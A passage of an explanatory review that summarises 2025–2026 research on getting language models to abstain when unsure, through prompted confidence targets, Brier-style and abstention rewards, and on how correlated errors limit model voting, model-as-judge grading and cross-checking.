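Stating the rules also gives developers a reason to adopt the check, which lowered every model's accuracy when the rules were hidden. Under stated rules, it raised every score. Scores rose even with no penalty because the procedure changed in that case, and the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

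Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a more elaborate prompt. They asked the model for its confidence, told it the payoffs (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and gave it five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, to see whether it had avoided an error or withheld a right answer. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions including many about obscure subjects.

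| Model and prompt | Answered, % | Wrong among those, % | Known answers given, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97.0 | 53.3 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0 | 22.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4 | 35.5 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 99.9 | 44.4 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 70.4 | 32.5 | 83.6 |
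| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6 | 32.2 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, question only | 96.3 | 68.3 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7 | 51.5 | 80.5 |

The last column gives the share of questions a model answered at once, among those it got right either at once or when forced to guess. The simple instruction made Llama useless, while I-CALM kept about four-fifths of Llama's right answers. For GPT-5 mini, a simpler method did slightly better than I-CALM. It kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest stated confidence, and 32.3% of them were wrong.

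None of the three models closely matched its decisions to the scoring. Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, but fewer than 70% of each model's answers were right. Always abstaining would have earned 0.40 points per question, compared with about 0.37 for Gemini, 0.34 for GPT-5 mini and 0.21 for Llama.

In a test with extreme payoffs, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to more than 99%, yet about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong in both cases. When abstaining earned 40 points, answering could never score higher, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it could answer correctly.

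In the November 2026 study of small open models, Moon separated the effect of mentioning abstention from the effect of the target. With a 75% target, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher target lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

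The higher target raised abstention rates by at most 3.4 points in four models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. These models had room to abstain more, so the result can't be explained by the limited room in models that abstain on over 90% of questions. The small models' decisions were also inconsistent on an average of 13.5% of questions, for instance declining at one target and answering at a stricter one.

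Moon then gave the models the probability that their own answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the target. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its decisions about its own answers still barely changed with the target.

The frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the target, so larger models may follow such rules better. But if a model abstains often under a 90% target, a tester has to try a 50% target too before concluding that the model is following the rule, because it might abstain just as often.

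Software can apply the target instead. Moon took the probability each model gave to its own answer being true, used labelled examples to convert it into an estimated chance of being right, and kept only answers whose estimate was above the target. At a 50% target, this kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. But the conversion doesn't always work on a different test. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and used it on PopQA with a 75% target, the result was worse than always abstaining.

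### A reward for honest confidence

Training can change how a model judges its own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and combined the usual reward for correctness with a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

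p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence accurately. Its average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns an average of −0.20, while stating 40% earns 0.16. If only correctness were rewarded, both would earn 0.40.

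The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out the same loophole in the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam reports.

Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities but one with no upper limit on its penalty, could make an absurd answer score better than an honest one. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer reported with zero confidence would earn 0. Honest answers would average above 0 only if their chance of being correct exceeded about 65%.

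Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. In one, they used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples. In the other, they used maths problems. They then tested each model on the kind of question it had been trained on and on five or six unrelated question sets.

| Training | Correct, same kind, % | Calibration error, same kind | Correct, other sets, % | Calibration error, other sets |
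|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Maths: correctness and Brier | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by at most two points and greatly improved calibration. On unfamiliar questions, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while training with the combined reward roughly halved the calibration error. The remaining error of 0.21 to 0.25 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

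The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

These models answer every question, so the reward doesn't reduce coverage (the share of questions answered). An operator can then decide which answers to show.

### Rewards for abstaining

In two papers from October 2026, researchers directly rewarded the decision to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the confidence target. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

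They trained with targets of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested with 65% and 85%. They compared this training with two methods that leave the answering model unchanged. One, a calibrated filter, works like Moon's software. The other, a learned selector, is a second copy of the model, trained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. All the training used TriviaQA, so they used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to test whether the results transfer to a different dataset.

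| Method | TriviaQA: answered, % | Wrong among those, % | Score | Natural Questions: answered, % | Wrong among those, % | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the target | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.141 | 57.1 | 74.1 | −0.279 |
| Training, penalty follows the target | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.009 | 10.0 | 48.5 | −0.023 |
| Training, fixed penalty | 46.3 | 31.0 | −0.027 | 23.4 | 58.5 | −0.077 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2 | 23.0 | 0.024 | 10.7 | 63.6 | −0.031 |
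| Learned selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 0.042 | 9.5 | 43.0 | −0.012 |

Training the answering model made it much more cautious, but its average score on TriviaQA was below the simple filter's. Results also varied too much across the three runs of each version to show that tying the penalty to the target helped. Terven and colleagues identify a possible obstacle in their method, which, like GRPO, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers, a higher target lowers every reward by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. The size of the target therefore affects learning directly only when some responses in the group are abstentions.

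The selector was the best method on TriviaQA. It also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78, and had a lower (better) Brier score, 0.154 compared with 0.189. On Natural Questions its AUROC was 0.79, but every method scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall, since a review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. After the researchers corrected the reviewed cases, the selector scored about −0.004, which is too close to 0 to distinguish it from always abstaining.

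*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer from retrieved documents. Its comparison method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. CalibraRL also subtracts a Brier penalty of up to half a point, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence.

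CalibraRL also adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right, which discourages abstaining on questions the model can usually answer. If one of six answers was right, abstaining earns about 0.44. If five were right, abstaining loses 0.44.

The table gives averages over three sets of questions, calculated from the published scores.

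| Model and reward | Right, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correctness only | 53.8 | 46.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42.2 | 20.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 55.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 38.3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL | 40.0 | 19.2 | 40.8 |

For Qwen, CalibraRL improved on TruthRL in both respects. For Llama, it removed about six wrong answers and about six right ones per hundred questions, which is no gain at a 50% target but would be a gain at 75%.

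CalibraRL reduced average calibration error from 0.30 to 0.22 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.26 for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues measured the error only on the questions each model answered and compared it only with the untrained models, so these figures can't be used to tell how much better CalibraRL is than TruthRL. Results on other datasets were mixed. A Llama model trained on TriviaQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, by 9.7 percentage points, but more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, by 1.4 points.

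### The cost of abstaining too much

A model that abstains to avoid errors may also withhold right answers. Compared with training for correctness alone, CalibraRL removed more than two-thirds of Llama's wrong answers and a third of its right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under a 90% target, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones, which may suit a question about a drug dose but not one about a film. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question and the user.

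Training can also make a model abstain far more than its target requires. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated targets of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%. On questions where the original model's estimated chance of answering correctly was above 75%, the trained model abstained about 95% of the time. Giving a model that always abstains a score of 0 doesn't prevent this, because many of the scores in these experiments were below 0. Testers therefore need to report how many questions a model answered as well as its score.

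Users may also prefer a model that always answers, which would discourage companies from training for caution. None of these experiments measured what users wanted. As a compromise, a model can answer and state its confidence, so the user can decide whether to rely on the answer. But Kalai and colleagues note that probabilities can sound unnatural, as in being "1/365 certain" of a birthday, and that some users disregard warnings. A model can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, but a test that grades responses only as right, wrong or abstaining gives no credit for either.

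### Ordinary conversation

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use. Training a model to follow stated confidence targets may not help in conversations that have none. When the prompt stated no rule, Moon's trained OLMo model abstained about 7 points less often than the original, because its training examples had taught it to answer in that case.

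The trained behavior also depended on the wording of the prompt. At the 75% target, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words. Training with four targets instead of two made the model answer less as the target rose, but the same line still undid its tendency to abstain. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B scored better at the 75% target than always abstaining would have, so the failure may be specific to one model and training recipe.

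An operator could put a target in the system prompt, where users would never have to think about it. That prompt often includes a request for brevity too, so the operator would need to test the target together with the rest of the prompt.

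## Using one model to check another

Even a cautious model makes mistakes, so developers often use other models to catch them. In a vote, several models answer the same question and software picks the most common answer. For a second opinion, one model reviews another's answer. A model can also act as a judge, grading answers to compare models in a test or to supply rewards during training.

These checks help most when the models make their errors independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the case for voting to the French mathematician Condorcet. In 1785 he showed that if voters are each right more than half the time and vote independently, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, until it is almost certain to be right.

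### Three votes on a yes-or-no question

Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the models always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, which is no better than a single model. If they give identical answers on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 15.2% of the time, halfway between the two.

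| | Majority wrong, % | All three agree, % | Wrong when all three agree, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10.4 | 52 | 1.5 |
| One model half the time | 15.2 | 76 | 13.7 |
| Errors always together | 20.0 | 100 | 20.0 |

The last column matters most to someone who trusts a unanimous answer. In the middle row, voting still removes about a quarter of the errors, but a unanimous answer is nine times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent models.

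The example assumes that the models are equally accurate and that every question is equally hard. It also allows only two answers, so two wrong votes always match. With more options, wrong votes can differ, which makes a wrong majority less likely. If some models are more accurate than others, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the best model alone, even if errors are independent. For example, when a model that is wrong 10% of the time votes with two that are wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 13.2% of the time.

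### A model as the answer key

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested what happens when one model grades others. The researchers took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard and used its answers as the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

The judge makes two kinds of grading mistake. It marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same error, and it marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Therefore

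judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the judge is wrong.

In this invented example, the judge misses 200 of 1,000 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 600 | 900 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 90 | 48 |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 50 | 120 |
| Marked right | 640 | 828 |

The true gap between the two models is 30 percentage points, but the judge measures about 19. An older judge could therefore hide part of a new model's improvement. The size of the bias may differ for the many judges that assess an answer directly instead of comparing it with their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

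### Twenty firms, the same rejections

Similar judgments can also matter when nobody combines them. In a second experiment, the same researchers had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertised the same job, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants its model scored highest.

If 20 firms each chose 25% of applicants at random to interview, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. With randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms. Applying to more firms therefore helps much less than it would if the firms' decisions were independent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfair rejections.

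Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that similar screening can benefit applicants on average. If firms all want the same people, those people get several offers and can choose the one they like best. The firms they turn down then hire someone else, so the number of jobs doesn't change.

One test used 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one vacancy. Successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher when every firm used the same model than when firms chose at random. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Firms did worse with a shared model because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated best.

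The reply is sound about averages, but the measure of job quality covers only people who were hired, so it can't show whether the same people are rejected every time. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how this could happen to qualified applicants. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random set of 1,000 training examples has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that set may then reject the same qualified person, and training more models on it would not add the missing examples.

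### How much agreement is worth

Hiring decisions have no answer key, but researchers have tested panels of models on questions that have one. Kohli gave nine model judges from seven families 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely explanation of an event, and in RewardBench, it picks the better of two replies.

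To estimate how much independent information a panel contains, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel correct, % | Best single judge correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
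| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

The comparison gives the single judge an advantage, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best one. On the first three tests, the correct answers are the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings.

On MNLI, the panel was still more accurate when all nine judges agreed. It was right on 90.9% of those items and 63.1% of the others. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Kohli attributes little of the shortfall to difficult questions. That conclusion is less secure, because the analysis measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss questions that only models find hard.

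Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons on one category of questions, using votes from ten small judges. They found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they counted every vote separately, but 52% of the time when they counted each question once.

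On hard questions, agreement between two companies' models can be weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model agreed on 48% to 63% of them. GPT-4.1 shared ten wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten with Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 34% and 45% of the answers each pair agreed on. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time, so agreement made an answer more likely to be right, but not nearly enough to settle a question. The sample was small, and at least one answer key may have been wrong.

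Models can also share a tendency to answer when the evidence is insufficient. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diagnose pupils' mistakes in 100 extracts from maths lessons. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with each other was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the diagnoses two human experts had agreed on was only 0.52 to 0.60. The models' majority vote scored 0.57 against the experts' diagnoses, below the best single model.

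The experts judged that 21% of the extracts contained too little information for a diagnosis, while each model gave that label to only 9% or 10%. In one extract, the recording broke off before the pupil's final answer, yet all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. Agreement among the experts' first judgments was only 0.59, so their joint diagnosis is not a perfect standard. Even so, the models' agreement alone would have made the task look much more settled than it was.

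### When a panel beats its best member

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every possible trio of 30 models on MMLU-Pro. In every trio, at least one of the weaker models correctly answered some questions that the best one missed, but the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of trios. The figure was 19% when Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared scores on the other half.

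Using several models can also be expensive. In a medical test, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a vote among twelve models cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and was slightly less accurate (88.0% versus 88.3%). The best four-model panel reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the single model's cost, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

Mixed panels have done better on some other tasks. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined ranked diagnoses from five companies' models on 2,133 written cases, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined list of five diagnoses included the right one more often than any single model's list, but its first choice was only about as accurate as the best model's. The open format probably helped, because wrong diagnoses can be spread over thousands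 of conditions, while right ones match.

A majority vote can also work. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, a panel graded the severity of complications after liver surgery with 79.4% accuracy, the highest in the study. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, instead trained software to judge which of three models' answers was most likely to be right. The software beat the best model by 4.6 percentage points and a majority vote by 8.1, so the vote did worse than the best model alone. Training the software requires questions with known answers.

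Agreement among a panel of models can also determine which answers to keep. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* found that accepting only the labels on which models agreed made the accepted labels more accurate but left more of the data unlabelled. This approach is useful if a person can label the rest.

### Choosing a checker that fails differently

A good checker is right where the main model is wrong, and the software or person using it can tell when to trust the checker. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) counts the wrong answers that a second model could correct and the right answers it could replace with wrong ones. Suppose the main model gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and the checker gets 700.

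| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main model right | 620 | 180 |
| Main model wrong | 80 | 120 |

If the two models' errors were independent, the checker would be right on 140 of the main model's 200 mistakes, but here it is right on only 80. If the system always used the checker's answer, it would also replace 180 correct answers with wrong ones. To improve accuracy, the system must accept the checker's useful corrections at more than 2.25 times the rate at which it accepts harmful ones (180/80).

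The system could instead check further whenever the models disagree. They disagree on 260 questions, and a reliable check of those would fix 80 errors. It would miss the 120 errors that both models made, so it would also be sensible to check a sample of the answers on which they agree.

To fill in such a table, a developer needs questions with trusted answers from the actual task, because a public leaderboard's total scores are not enough. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such questions to choose a voting method, and Kohli's estimates settled after about 200.

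A model's company is a weak guide to which other models share its errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel on MNLI each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models. This fits the leaderboard results, where a shared company mattered less than high accuracy on HELM.

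Leading models and small downloadable ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but small models make more mistakes. On RewardBench, a panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three leading models from different companies. On a safety test where the leading models had less of an advantage, the larger panel was right more often, 71.3% to 68.0%. A checker therefore has to be accurate enough as well as different from the model it checks.

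A developer who has no trusted answers to test against could use Tieman and Markou's compression method to compare how candidate models write, though it predicts shared errors only weakly. Tieman and Markou also recommend comparing whole set-ups, including instructions, memory and tools. A checker that has to open the current official page may fail differently from a main system that answers from memory, even if both use the same model.

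A person can be a more independent checker than another model. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. But when all five of a model's diagnoses were wrong, an individual physician included the right one 30% to 38% of the time. The models were also more likely to share a wrong first choice with each other than with a physician. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the size of the benefit may have changed.

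### Checks outside the models

Developers can sometimes use a more direct check than another model's opinion. Running a program shows whether it crashes and whether it gives the expected result on the cases tested. Three models could all recommend the "append" function, which has been removed from Pandas, but running the code would expose the mistake. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, though. If one model writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can make both wrong.

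The best check on a fact that changes is usually a dated official source. Three assistants might all give the old museum price of €38, but the museum's current price page would show the right one. The reader still has to check that the page applies to the right place and period. A model can also make mistakes when reading the page, as Qwen3-8B did when it accepted outdated claims despite being given the correct page.

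A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. It can reject an argument that several models have marked as correct. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Models can help check answers by writing tests, finding official pages or translating proofs into Lean. Many questions can't be checked in these ways, such as whether a pupil has misunderstood a concept or which of two essays is better. For those, a developer can have people judge a sample without seeing the models' answers, then measure how often the models agree on an answer that the people reject.
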